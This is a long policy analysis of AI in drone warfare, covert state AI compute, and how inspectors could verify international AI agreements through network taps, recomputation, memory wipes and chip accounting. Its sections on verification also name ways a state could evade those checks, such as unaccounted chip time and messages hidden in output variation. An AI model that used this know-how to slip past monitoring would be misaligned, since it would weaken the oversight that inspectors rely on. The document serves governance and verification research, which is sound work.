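The simplest job for AI on a drone is to finish an attack after a person has chosen the target. Russia's Molniya, a foam and plywood drone, works this way. The operator locks on to an object in the camera image. The software tracks the object by its contrast and movement, so it can't distinguish a tank from a tractor, but it can follow the target until impact even if the radio link fails.

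Target recognition goes further, because the model finds vehicles or people in the image by itself. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the range at which Ukrainian drones can do this has grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in good conditions.

A drone can also navigate without satellite signals. Russia's V2U strike drone compares its camera view with stored photographs of the terrain, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets in Ukraine from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones could achieve what had taken eight or nine. CSIS relied heavily on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers,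 some of whom sell the technology.

Coordination between drones is less mature. V2Us fly in groups of six or seven, and CSIS suggests that they recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, though it can't confirm this. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that any have reached the front.

Small language models on an operator's tablet could translate intercepted messages or summarise reports. There is much less public evidence of this than of drones that use computer vision. Russia builds military applications on open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, whose smaller versions run on a laptop. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes a Chinese military language model, Tianji, whose maker claims more than 70 uses, including strikes on targets that may soon move. Tianji's customers are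 mainly commands, academies and arms companies, so it probably runs in data centres.

### What fits in 16 gigabytes

Most of the AI computers identified in Russian weapons belong to Nvidia's Jetson family, which the company sells for robots and other small machines. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* identifies the missile's computer as a Jetson Orin NX with 16 gigabytes of memory. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives the price of the module in the V2U attack drone as $249, the same as Nvidia's kit for the smaller Orin Nano.

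The table compares both modules with an H100. The speeds are Nvidia's peak ratings for 8-bit arithmetic, which assume that the chip can skip half the multiplications.

| | Orin Nano | Orin NX | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 8 GB | 16 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory read per second | 102 GB | 102 GB | 3,350 GB |
| Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | 67 | 157 | 3,958 |
| Maximum power | 25 W | 40 W | 700 W |

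A model with $N$ billion weights, stored at $b$ bits each, takes up

$$M = \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

gigabytes. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight therefore needs 500 gigabytes, 31 times what the Orin NX has. Even at one bit per weight, which would probably ruin the model, it would need 125.

If the drone kept the weights on a solid-state drive and fetched them as needed, Mistral Large 4 would take about 3.5 seconds to produce each token. The model uses 49 billion weights for each token, or about 25 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and a fast solid-state drive reads 7 gigabytes a second. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers nearly 100 metres in 3.5 seconds.

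Vision models fit easily in either module's memory. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, an open-source program that finds objects in images, according to CSIS. Its largest standard version has about 87 million weights and needs under 0.2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. A language model with 8 billion weights also fits, taking up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Either module could read it from memory fast enough to generate about 25 tokens a second.

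A state could run its covert model in a larger vehicle, such as a ship or a mobile command post. The 16 H100s that can hold Mistral Large 4 would draw 16 to 32 kilowatts, which a generator on a trailer can supply. However, the state would have to take those chips from its hidden stock.

### What investigators found in the wreckage

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that it flew in a group of about six drones that transmitted no radio signals. They had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas to communicate with an operator. Because the Jetson wasn't encrypted, Ukrainian experts could see the stored terrain images and the kinds of target the software was trained to attack. The experts believe a person chose the petrol station and the drone then chose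 what to hit there, such as a propane tank.

The missing antennas show only that nobody was steering the drone. The list of targets in its software is better evidence that it chose its own target. Reporters photographed Jetson computers in two other wrecks, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

The V2U may have reached full autonomy earlier. CSIS reports that drones intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems, while those from October and November had no communication equipment. It also says that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route, circled above a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. CSIS treats this as the drones' own decision. But V2Us intercepted a month later still had modems, and UNITED24 Media says that operators could take control through a Ukrainian mobile network, so a person may have redirected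 the seven drones.

The table lists the main cases. All the Russian hardware comes from Ukrainian examinations of wreckage.

| System | Computer found | What the AI reportedly does | Known numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2U drone | Jetson Orin | Navigates by camera, chooses targets, flies in groups | Groups of up to seven |
| Molniya drone | Jetson Orin in the autonomous version | Follows a chosen target; the autonomous version chooses its own | About 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025, with no count of autonomous ones |
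| Shahed MS001 drone | Jetson Orin | Identifies targets | No published total |
| S-71M cruise missile | Jetson Orin NX | Unknown | No published total |
| Ukrainian AI-enhanced drones | Various cheap chips | Recognise targets and navigate | An order for 10,000 in 2024, when Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones |

A Ukrainian military official made the claim about the Shahed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Ukraine's defence intelligence said only that the Jetson in the missile "may indicate" the use of AI, as ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) reports. CSIS counted 705 AI-relevant components in recovered Russian drones, but its 465 processors include every type that could theoretically run AI, so the total is weak evidence of how many drones were autonomous.

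Basic AI is much more common on drones than full autonomy. CSIS says that every mass-produced Molniya, a Russian drone, can follow a target on its own. The first version of the Molniya reportedly cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for the Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian drone. The Lancet made only about 400 flights in September 2025.

### Why chip controls miss these modules

Proposed AI agreements focus mostly on large groups of data-centre chips, and drone computers add little to the total when inspectors count computing power. If every drone Ukraine built in 2024 had carried an Orin Nano module, their combined peak speed would have equalled that of about 34,000 H100s, less than 0.2 per cent of the world's stock. But each drone needs only its own module, so a small amount of total computing power can still equip a very large force.

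Export controls based on speed also miss the chips in these devices. The American rule of October 2023 scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The speed excludes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The H100 scores about 15,800 and the Orin NX about 630. The main threshold is 4,800, and the lowest threshold for any chip is 1,600.

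Other rules cover sales to Russia. TechSpot's *Russia field-testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia* says that the United States has effectively banned exports of advanced chips to Russia since 2022, and Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that Jetsons aren't available there. The modules still reach Russia because anyone can buy them elsewhere and post them, and Nvidia says that many resellers offer used ones. American investigators estimate that $17 million of Nvidia hardware reached Russia through grey markets in 2023. At $249 each, that would buy 68,000 modules, enough for two and a half years of Molniya-2 launches at the September 2025 rate, although some of the money was probably spent on other products.

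Recent American measures still concentrate on data centres:

- A Commerce Department rule from November 2026 restricts exports to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*.
- The proposed Chip Security Act would make manufacturers track where advanced AI processors are, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.
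- Nvidia's own tracking tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

This may change. EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026) reported at the end of November that officials were considering tighter rules for Jetsons but hadn't decided which models to include.

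Tighter rules might slow Russia down. American companies made 57 per cent of the processors that CSIS counted, and according to EconoTimes, developers who switch to another chip would have to revise and test their software. Tighter rules would do much less against China, which makes its own chips. A program as small as YOLOv5 can also run on a good phone, so it doesn't need a Jetson. An agreement to count every chip that can guide a drone would have to cover those in phones, cars and security cameras.

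### What a covert model could add

A state could transfer some of its covert model's ability to a small model through distillation. The large model produces answers for many examples, and developers train the small model to reproduce those answers. For a drone, the large model might label vehicles in a million frames of battlefield video, and the small model would learn from those labels to find vehicles on its own.

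Suppose each frame takes 1,000 tokens to read and 100 to label. At a tenth of LMSYS's reading speed and with two copies per chip, the teacher would need about 700 H100-hours, or seven hours on 100 H100s. Training a program the size of YOLOv5 on the labelled frames would take a few more hours at most.

Distilling a language model takes longer but still needs few chips. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them answers from R1. If each example was 5,000 tokens long, 100 H100s could generate them all in under five days in the low case. The same chips could then train a student model with 7 billion weights on that text once in just over an hour.

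The covert model could also write the drone's guidance software. 100 H100s could have completed the Bun rewrite, a large software project, in at most 34 days, though guidance software also needs flight tests. For a single surprise attack, the state would need the model to plan only once, but in a long war it would have to keep the model running to make new plans every day.

Limits on deployment would do almost nothing to stop the one-off jobs. The state could use its hidden chips for a week, copy the student model onto every drone, then erase the teacher model or dismantle the site. Inspectors who arrived a month later would find nothing running. Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern inference and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

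The state would have to retrain its drones as the enemy changed its camouflage and decoys, but seven hours a week on 100 H100s is very little compute. The retraining might not need a data centre. Kronshtadt advertises Mushtra-E, a system that retrains drone vision models on footage from a unit's own flights, including a version for use in the field. CSIS doubts many of the company's claims, but retraining a small vision model doesn't take much hardware.

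The main objection is that the student can't do what made the covert model dangerous. A student trained to recognise tanks can't find flaws in software or design a pathogen. Student language models keep more general ability, but they do much worse than their teachers on hard problems. In DeepSeek's tests, a student with 7 billion weights scored 93 per cent on a standard mathematics test, compared with 97 per cent for its teacher, R1. On a harder programming test, it scored 38 per cent, compared with R1's 66. A state could therefore distil a routine skill fairly well, but would lose much of the ability to solve unsolved problems.

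The covert model would also improve battlefield results less than its quality suggests. If 70 to 80 per cent of drones with simple navigation software already hit their targets, perfect software could raise the number of hits per drone by at most about 40 per cent. Permitted models could label the training images nearly as well as the covert model, and Ukrainian companies already get useful results from small datasets and open-source programs. The state would still need explosives, recent footage and trained crews, and CSIS concludes that training matters more than hardware alone in deciding battles.

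The covert model could matter more for tasks that today's drones do badly, such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians or getting hundreds of drones past air defences without radio contact. If the model found a much better method that fitted in 16 gigabytes, the state could install it on every drone as a software update. This would be a high-leverage use, as defined earlier, and 100 chips might be enough.

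Nobody knows whether such a method exists. Strider and SCSP expect that the Chinese military's larger ambition, robots that perceive and act for themselves in combat, will take massive amounts of computing to develop. If they are right, a state could train a better tank detector in a week on 100 hidden chips, but developing such robots would take an effort large enough that inspectors would have a good chance of finding it.

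## Adjusting the estimate for falling costs and for other states' AI

Any estimate of what a hidden fleet can do soon goes out of date, because the same work takes less computing every year. A fleet that is 100 times too small for some use today could become large enough in four or five years without adding chips. But other states benefit from the same improvements, and those that run AI openly can also keep adding chips. By the time the hidden fleet can do the work, the state that owns it may be further behind its rivals than it is today.

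### How long a small fleet takes to become large enough

Suppose a use needs $k$ times as many chips as the state has hidden, and the computing needed for that use falls by a factor of $g$ each year. The fleet becomes large enough after

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

years. If $k$ is 100, that takes 4.2 years at $g = 3$, 2 years at $g = 10$ and 1.2 years at $g = 50$.

Because of the logarithm, a large error in $k$ changes the number of years needed only a little. At $g = 3$, a fleet that is 1,000 times too small needs 6.3 years, about two years more than one that is 100 times too small. A hundredfold gap is wide enough for a firm conclusion about what a state can do today, but we can infer little from it about what the state could do in five years.

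The same formula gives the time at which a use falls below the detection floor. If a use takes a million chips now and $g$ is 3, it will take 10,000 in 4.2 years, and satellites might miss a site of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that searches for hidden sites would stop working before the tracking of new chips does. They call the point at which a control stops working its "enforcement breaking point". Astral Codex Ten warns that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, any deal between states that works will depend on trust.

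The formula applies only to work that the covert model can already do at some price. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) summarised a test of six models on Epoch's own work tasks. The six included the two strongest on its capabilities index, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Cheaper computing would let a state run more copies of a model with such limits, but they might all fail at the same tasks. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models AI research and separates efficiency, which is how much work a unit of computing does on tasks AI can perform, from capability, which is the share of tasks AI can perform at all. In that model, neither can make up for a lack of the other for long.

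### Why published rates differ

The fastest published declines are in prices. Epoch AI compared the price per token of models that reached the same score on six benchmarks, and found that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. For GPT-4's level on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 per year. Epoch AI is less sure that the fastest declines will last, because they all came in the latest year of its data. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, an analysis of two coding benchmarks, gives a rate equivalent to a factor of 64 per year.

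The fall in price per token overstates the saving if newer models use more tokens to reach the same score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore prices whole benchmark runs, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell about fivefold a year on graduate-level science questions and twelvefold a year on competition mathematics. For software engineering, the paper had only 13 data points, too few to establish whether the price fell at all.

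Token counts can also fall while prices per token rise. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, scoring about 27 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. But the newer model's tokens cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell only threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

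These figures are all prices, but the estimate for a hidden fleet depends on how much computing is saved. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate this saving by looking only at open-weight models, which leave little room for high profits because any company can run them. Prices for a given score fell 4.6-fold a year in science and 4.7-fold in mathematics. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, which lowers the cost of computing by about 30 per cent a year, they found a remaining fall of a little over 3-fold a year.

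This is the best available estimate of $g$ for a fleet with fixed chips, but it is shaky. The 90 per cent interval for science questions runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The result also depends on counting only models that offered the best value when they came out. Across all the open-weight models in the data, the compute needed for a given science score didn't measurably fall.

Tadepalli combines the same estimate with three estimates of how fast training has become more efficient, so the two results aren't independent. The combined estimate is a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Training efficiency is a different quantity, as Tadepalli acknowledges, but it has been measured for longer. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a finding that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by 97.7 per cent between 2012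 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest rate. It estimates that list prices per token for models of constant quality fell by about 40 per cent a year, a factor of 1.7, from January 2025 to July 2026. Prices fell only in 2025 and were flat in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu's index includes models that a careful buyer would never choose, but that explains only part of the gap between this rate and the faster ones. The cheapest models above a fixed quality fell in price by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year.

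Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but had token counts from only one summer and withdrew the result given in an earlier version. Zhu cites a separate estimate by Emberson and Roodman, of Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models used in that estimate, too few to test it.

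| Estimate | What fell | Factor per year | Years to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* | Price of a given coding score | 64 | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI | Price per token at GPT-4's level on science questions | 40 | 1.2 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cost of completing tasks at a given level | 13 | 1.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given benchmark score | 5–10 | 2–2.9 |
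| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, without cheaper hardware and competition | 3 | 4.2 |
| Tadepalli | Computing for a given result, four estimates combined | 2.5 | 5 |
| Zhu | List price per token at constant quality | 1.7 | 9 |

A factor of 2.5 to 3 is the most reasonable choice for a hidden fleet. It could be too low for a model near the frontier, because costs fall fastest for the newest abilities. In the data that Gundlach and colleagues used, the price of reaching the highest band of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell 1.7-fold.

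### Which savings a hidden fleet can use

Lower profit margins don't help a state that runs its own chips, because they don't reduce the amount of compute it needs. On the mathematics test, prices fell nearly twelvefold a year across all models but less than fivefold among open-weight ones, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition explains part of the difference.

Prices can also understate savings in compute. H100 rental prices rose by about half between January and August 2026. If the companies that run models faced similar increases, Zhu's flat prices would mean that compute per token fell by about a third. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that a chip shortage will raise the price of the best models further, especially for agents that process long texts.

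Better hardware helps only a state that can get it. Each new shipment gives inspectors another chance to detect the state's activity, and if the state tries to stay hidden by no longer buying chips, it gets none of the benefit of better hardware.

Anyone can use better software if developers publish it, but much of the saving comes from replacing the model. In Zhu's data, list prices for models already on sale fell by only about 7 per cent a year, and the rest of the decline came from new models that did more for a similar price. List prices may lag behind costs, so the 7 per cent figure probably understates the saving from running an old model on better software. Still, a state that keeps the same covert weights for five years should expect much less than a threefold saving each year.

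The state could download a newer public model that does the same work with less compute, but its rivals would have that model too. To use less compute and keep its advantage, the state has to distil its secret model into a smaller one, which may lose some of the ability that made the original worth hiding.

An AI treaty would probably also slow efficiency gains, because they depend on research. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times more efficient. Recent gains came while staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. If staff numbers stopped growing and people did all the research, efficiency would improve about sixfold in five years, compared with a hundredfold on the recent trend. The gain would be larger if researchers today often duplicate each other's work, or if AI took over much of the research.

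One *AI 2040* author imagines a covert project operating after a shutdown of AI development. Its algorithms improve even more slowly, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 a year, or ten- to a hundredfold in about a decade. At that rate, closing a hundredfold gap would take 10 to 20 years.

### The newest abilities cost more to run

The best available models have become more expensive to run, even as any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the highest-scoring model on each of their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. On the science questions, about half of the apparent progress came with higher spending.

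The price of inference can fall while the cost of the best answers rises. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much inference, that answer costs ten times as much as the old one. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3, whose most expensive setting cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. At $2 per H100-hour, that is 1,500 H100-hours per task, so 1,000 H100s could attempt only 16 such tasks a day.

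A state that always runs the newest kind of model can therefore run fewer copies each year. If running costs at the frontier tripled every year and reflected only the amount of computing used, a fleet that can run 200,000 copies now could run about 22,000 in two years. At the 18-fold rate, it could run about 600.

The cost of inference matters less to a state that can wait. Suppose a job costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it, a price Epoch AI uses as an example. If costs then fall 5- to 10-fold a year, the same job costs between $500 and $2,000 two years later. But if the state wants the ability because nobody else has it yet, it can't wait two years for the cost to fall.

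### Five years with a fixed fleet

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. That rate can't last long, because five more years of it would bring nearly 8 billion H100-equivalents, which at today's power per chip would need about twice the electricity the world generates. Suppose instead that the world's declared capacity doubles every year from 20 million H100-equivalents, while a state's hidden capacity stays at 10,000. Suppose also that software cuts the computing needed for a given task threefold a year for everyone, and that the hidden chips all keep working. The table counts copies of a model with today's abilities, starting from 20 per chip.

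| Year | Copies on the hidden fleet | Declared H100-equivalents | Hidden fleet as a share of declared chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 20 million | 0.05% |
| 1 | 600,000 | 40 million | 0.025% |
| 2 | 1.8 million | 80 million | 0.013% |
| 3 | 5.4 million | 160 million | 0.006% |
| 4 | 16 million | 320 million | 0.003% |
| 5 | 49 million | 640 million | 0.0016% |

The state can run 243 times as many copies at the end as at the start, but its share of the world's chips has fallen 32-fold. Software gains don't change the share because both sides get them. If software efficiency grows by a factor of $g$ each year and the stock of declared chips grows by a factor of $G$, then after $t$ years the hidden fleet's capacity has been multiplied by $g^t$ and its share by $1/G^t$.

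The state's share would fall faster if it got less of the software gain than its rivals. With a yearly software gain of twofold for the state and threefold for everyone else, its share would fall threefold a year instead of twofold. Counting in H100-equivalents also overstates an old fleet's relative capacity to run agents, because newer chips have improved more at running agents than at arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The state could fall behind a single leading laboratory even faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the growth of OpenAI's computing power at around fourfold a year.

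### Which uses depend on which measure

The number of copies a state can run matters most where nobody is competing with it. Surveillance of its own population is the clearest example. One copy for every 100 of China's 1.4 billion people would come to 14 million copies, 70 times what the fleet of 10,000 can run today. At $g = 3$ the fleet could run them after 3.9 years, and no number of chips in other countries would protect the people it watched. (The state would hide this work only if the agreement or its inspectors stopped it from using declared chips.)

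Designing weapons, writing guidance software for drones, and attacking unmaintained networks also depend mainly on absolute capacity. 100 chips are already enough for many of these jobs, so falling costs would mostly let smaller states and private groups attempt them too.

Economic power depends much more on the relative measure. If we generously count each copy as a full worker, 10,000 chips can do the work of about 900,000 people. To match a tenth of China's workforce, the fleet would have to do 83 times as much work, which takes four years at $g = 3$. The extra output would be real, but by then the declared world would have 32,000 times as many chips as the hidden fleet doing the same kind of work, so China would have gained almost nothing on its rivals by hiding it.

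Success in an AI research race also depends on how a state's AI compares with its rivals'. The same is true of trading on financial markets, where other investors use AI to look for the same opportunities. The cost of a cyber attack depends on the victim's defenses. A network with old, unpatched flaws gets cheaper to attack every year, but one whose owner keeps using better AI to find and fix flaws may get more expensive to attack.

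Military discoveries are harder to classify. If the state found a way to detect submarines, it could use that method no matter how many chips its rivals had. But rivals with far more chips might find the same method first, or find a way to hide the submarines again, so the state's compute relative to its rivals' affects how long the advantage lasts.

The share of chips is an incomplete measure if the covert model is better than any permitted one. By Ord's rule of thumb for inference scaling, a rival with 2,000 times as many chips could use them all on the same number of tasks and match a covert model trained with about 200 times as much compute. After five years on the table's path, the rival's 64,000-fold lead in chips could make up for a 2,300-fold gap in training compute. Both figures extrapolate the rule well beyond the evidence for it. In fields where extra inference does keep helping,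 though, members of an agreement that limits the capability of permitted models would still have a strong defence, provided they have plenty of chips.

### Abundant AI or almost none

In *AI 2040*'s Plan A, the agreement provides that defence. Astral Codex Ten describes people in every country using millions to billions of monitored expert-level AIs by the mid-2030s. A state with 100,000 hidden chips would add one more group of AI workers to the many already in use, so the same scenario author expects it to gain little.

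He is less confident about a world that has dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. If the declared stock fell from 20 million H100-equivalents to 200,000, a hidden fleet of 100,000 would be a third of the world's AI computing, up from half a per cent. No rival could then use millions of copies of an AI to search its own software for flaws.

He doesn't think the answer is obvious, and there are good reasons to doubt that the hidden fleet would win. The covert project would have no new published research to copy, and it might run out of working chips. With chip factories closed, each hidden chip would be more valuable but impossible to replace. If chips do wear out in about five years, most of a fleet hidden in 2030 would no longer work by 2040.

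Other readers of the scenario would rather restrict the supply of chips and let research on algorithms continue. In the five-year case, this would put $G$ close to 1 and $g$ well above 1. The hidden fleet could then run more copies every year without losing its share. This outcome is better for the cheating state than either doubling the world's chips or stopping the research.

Governments could reduce this risk by switching chips off instead of destroying them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which inspectors continuously check that idle hardware stays off. If someone discovered a covert project, the other parties could turn their chips back on and regain most of their lead in computing within days or weeks. They would still need time to catch up if the covert model had become much better than theirs. Each party would also have to trust the others not to restart first.

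## Deciding whether verification should cover deployment as well as training

An agreement that limits only training leaves a state free to run a covert model on all its declared chips, which in China's case is about 2 million H100-equivalents. If inspectors also check what declared data centres run, the state can use only its hidden chips, which probably number no more than about 5 per cent of the declared ones. These checks are worth adding mainly because they would slow secret AI research. They wouldn't prevent uses that need only a few dozen chips. They also wouldn't make secret training any less dangerous, because a state that leaves the agreement can, within days, run its covert model on every chip it controls.

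### Four rules and what they miss

Governments could adopt any of these four rules, separately or together.

| Rule | What inspectors must check | What a state could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training runs | No chips, declared or hidden, take part in a run above the limit | Run a stolen model, or one it trained before the agreement, on any chips it has |
| Register of large chip clusters | Where the chips are and who owns them | Run anything on registered chips, or use clusters too small to register |
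| Checks on what declared data centres run | The work that each site reports accounts for its chips' time | Use hidden sites, or the part of the chips' time that inspectors can't account for |
| Lists of permitted models and uses | Every model is on the list, and nobody uses one for a banned purpose | Use hidden sites, or disguise a banned use as a permitted one |

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combines a limit on training with a register of chips. It bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1, which took about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, would have been illegal under these rules. The treaty also bans keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

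Sixteen H100s are the practical minimum for running a model the size of Mistral Large 4. A state could therefore run 32 to 320 copies of such a model without breaking the chip rule. Inspectors also can't enforce a 16-chip limit by looking for sites, because satellites may miss sites 600 times as large. The low limit is still useful, because any larger undeclared cluster is a violation in itself, so inspectors who find one don't have to prove what it was running.

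The training limits would weaken over time. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in about four years a training run at the monitoring threshold would produce a model as capable as one trained at the banned level today. This is one reason the draft also restricts research on algorithms.

MIRI's draft is meant to stop development before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe when run. The draft accepts that if such a model already exists, or one that could automate much of AI research, governments must control inference too, with more invasive measures. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude leads a quarter of the company's research, so the second kind of model may not be far off.

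A milder version of the third rule would fix how companies divide their chips. Rodriguez and Cox give the example of 80 per cent for serving customers and 20 per cent for research and development. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the split between training and inference as something inspectors could verify now or soon. But a state could run a covert model for its weapons laboratory and report the work as serving customers. For similar reasons, Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that inspectors need evidence about individual pieces of work, not just totals.

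Cankaya's examples of stricter rules include requiring approval of every model before deployment, even inside the company that made it, and banning uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. The hardest violation to detect is an approved model doing banned work, because inspectors have to understand what the user wanted. A covert model is easier to catch because inspectors only need to establish that the output came from a model that isn't on the list of approved models. They don't need a list of permitted uses to do this.

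### How inspectors could check running models

Inspectors could record the data entering and leaving a data centre by attaching devices called network taps to its cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that computes a hash of all this traffic, which is a short code that changes if the data changes but can't be used to reconstruct it. The operator keeps the data, and the inspectors receive the hashes and timestamps. If the operator later changes the record, it won't match the hashes.

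Inspectors then recompute a random sample. In Cankaya's design, they choose some of the hashes, and the operator must put the matching data into a sealed computer that can release only a result both sides agreed on beforehand. The computer runs the declared model on the recorded input and compares the answer with the recorded output. If a covert model produced that output, the two will almost certainly differ. Inspectors who check 460 random outputs have a 99 per cent chance of catching a state that falsifies 1 per cent of its outputs, by the formula Shavit used for sampling chips.

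This works only if the model gives the same answer when rerun. Small differences in how chips calculate can change the output, so an honest operator may fail the test. Prototypes that allow for this have left about 1 per cent of output unexplained, and a state could also use the variation to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that modern inference software is repeatable to the last bit, provided inspectors know certain details of how the original calculation ran. If that holds across commercial systems, inspectors could treat any mismatch as suspicious.

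Taps record only what crosses the cables, so they would miss secret work on a chip that sends nothing out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe compute accounting as a way to detect this. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips did, and inspectors re-run some of the jobs to check the entries. They then add up the chip-hours and see whether enough are unaccounted for to allow a violation. Power meters can help check the total, but Kimpson and colleagues found that even under their most favourable assumptions, a meter could miss hidden work equal to 5.9 per cent of a chip's capacity.

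Power readings are also a poor way to tell training from inference. Training alternates between calculation and communication, so its power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three decision rules on five workloads that weren't training, including inference with requests arriving in regular bursts. Every rule classed all five as training in at least 97 per cent of recordings. Two of the rules also missed an asynchronous training run about half the time. Inspectors relying on power data alone would therefore struggle to enforce even a limit on training.

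Inspectors could also make operators clear their machines' memory at intervals, which would erase a covert model's weights. The inspector sends a short seed, and the machine uses it to generate enough random-looking numbers to fill its memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. If the machine returns the correct numbers, the generated numbers must fill almost all its memory, which leaves no room for the weights. The operator then reloads an approved model.

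Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tested memory wipes on H200s and estimated that wiping a tray of newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes. At one wipe a day, the operator would lose 3 per cent of the machine's time. If the machine also has 15 terabytes of disk storage, a wipe could take more than 24 hours, so daily wipes would leave no time for anything else. Operators would probably have to keep their disks separate from the machines that run models. Amodo Design expects less than a gigabyte of data per system to remain after a wipe, whereas Mistral Large 4 needs 610 gigabytes in compressed form.

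### How accurate do the checks need to be?

Running 2 million chips for a year gives 17.5 billion chip-hours. The table shows the small share of that total that some violations would need, using the higher estimates of the compute for each.

| Violation | H100-hours | Share of the declared fleet's year |
|---|---|---|
| A software job like the Bun rewrite | 82,500 | 0.0005% |
| A training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP | 690,000 | 0.004% |
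| A month of attacks on 10,000 poorly defended organisations | 860,000 | 0.005% |
| A training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP | 69 million | 0.4% |
| 30,000 research agents for a year | 131 million | 0.75% |

No method of accounting for chip time is nearly accurate enough to rule out the first three. A sensible target would be 0.5 per cent, because that is 10,000 chips, about as many as a determined state could probably hide in a secret building. If the checks were much tighter, the state would use the building instead. Power meters, even at their best, miss the target by a factor of 12. The prototypes that leave 1 per cent of output unexplained are within a factor of two, but they test output, not chip time.

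Training is easier to prevent by other means, because it needs far more communication between chips than inference does. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the speed of connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. The text that running models produce would still get through, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a model together. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but not the operator's code.

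A limit like this does not stop a state from running a covert model that already exists, since 128 H100s can hold eight copies of Mistral Large 4's weights. It may not fully stop training either. Much of reinforcement learning is inference, so a state could do some of that inference on declared chips and update the weights on hidden ones. Even governments that care only about training therefore have some reason to check inference.

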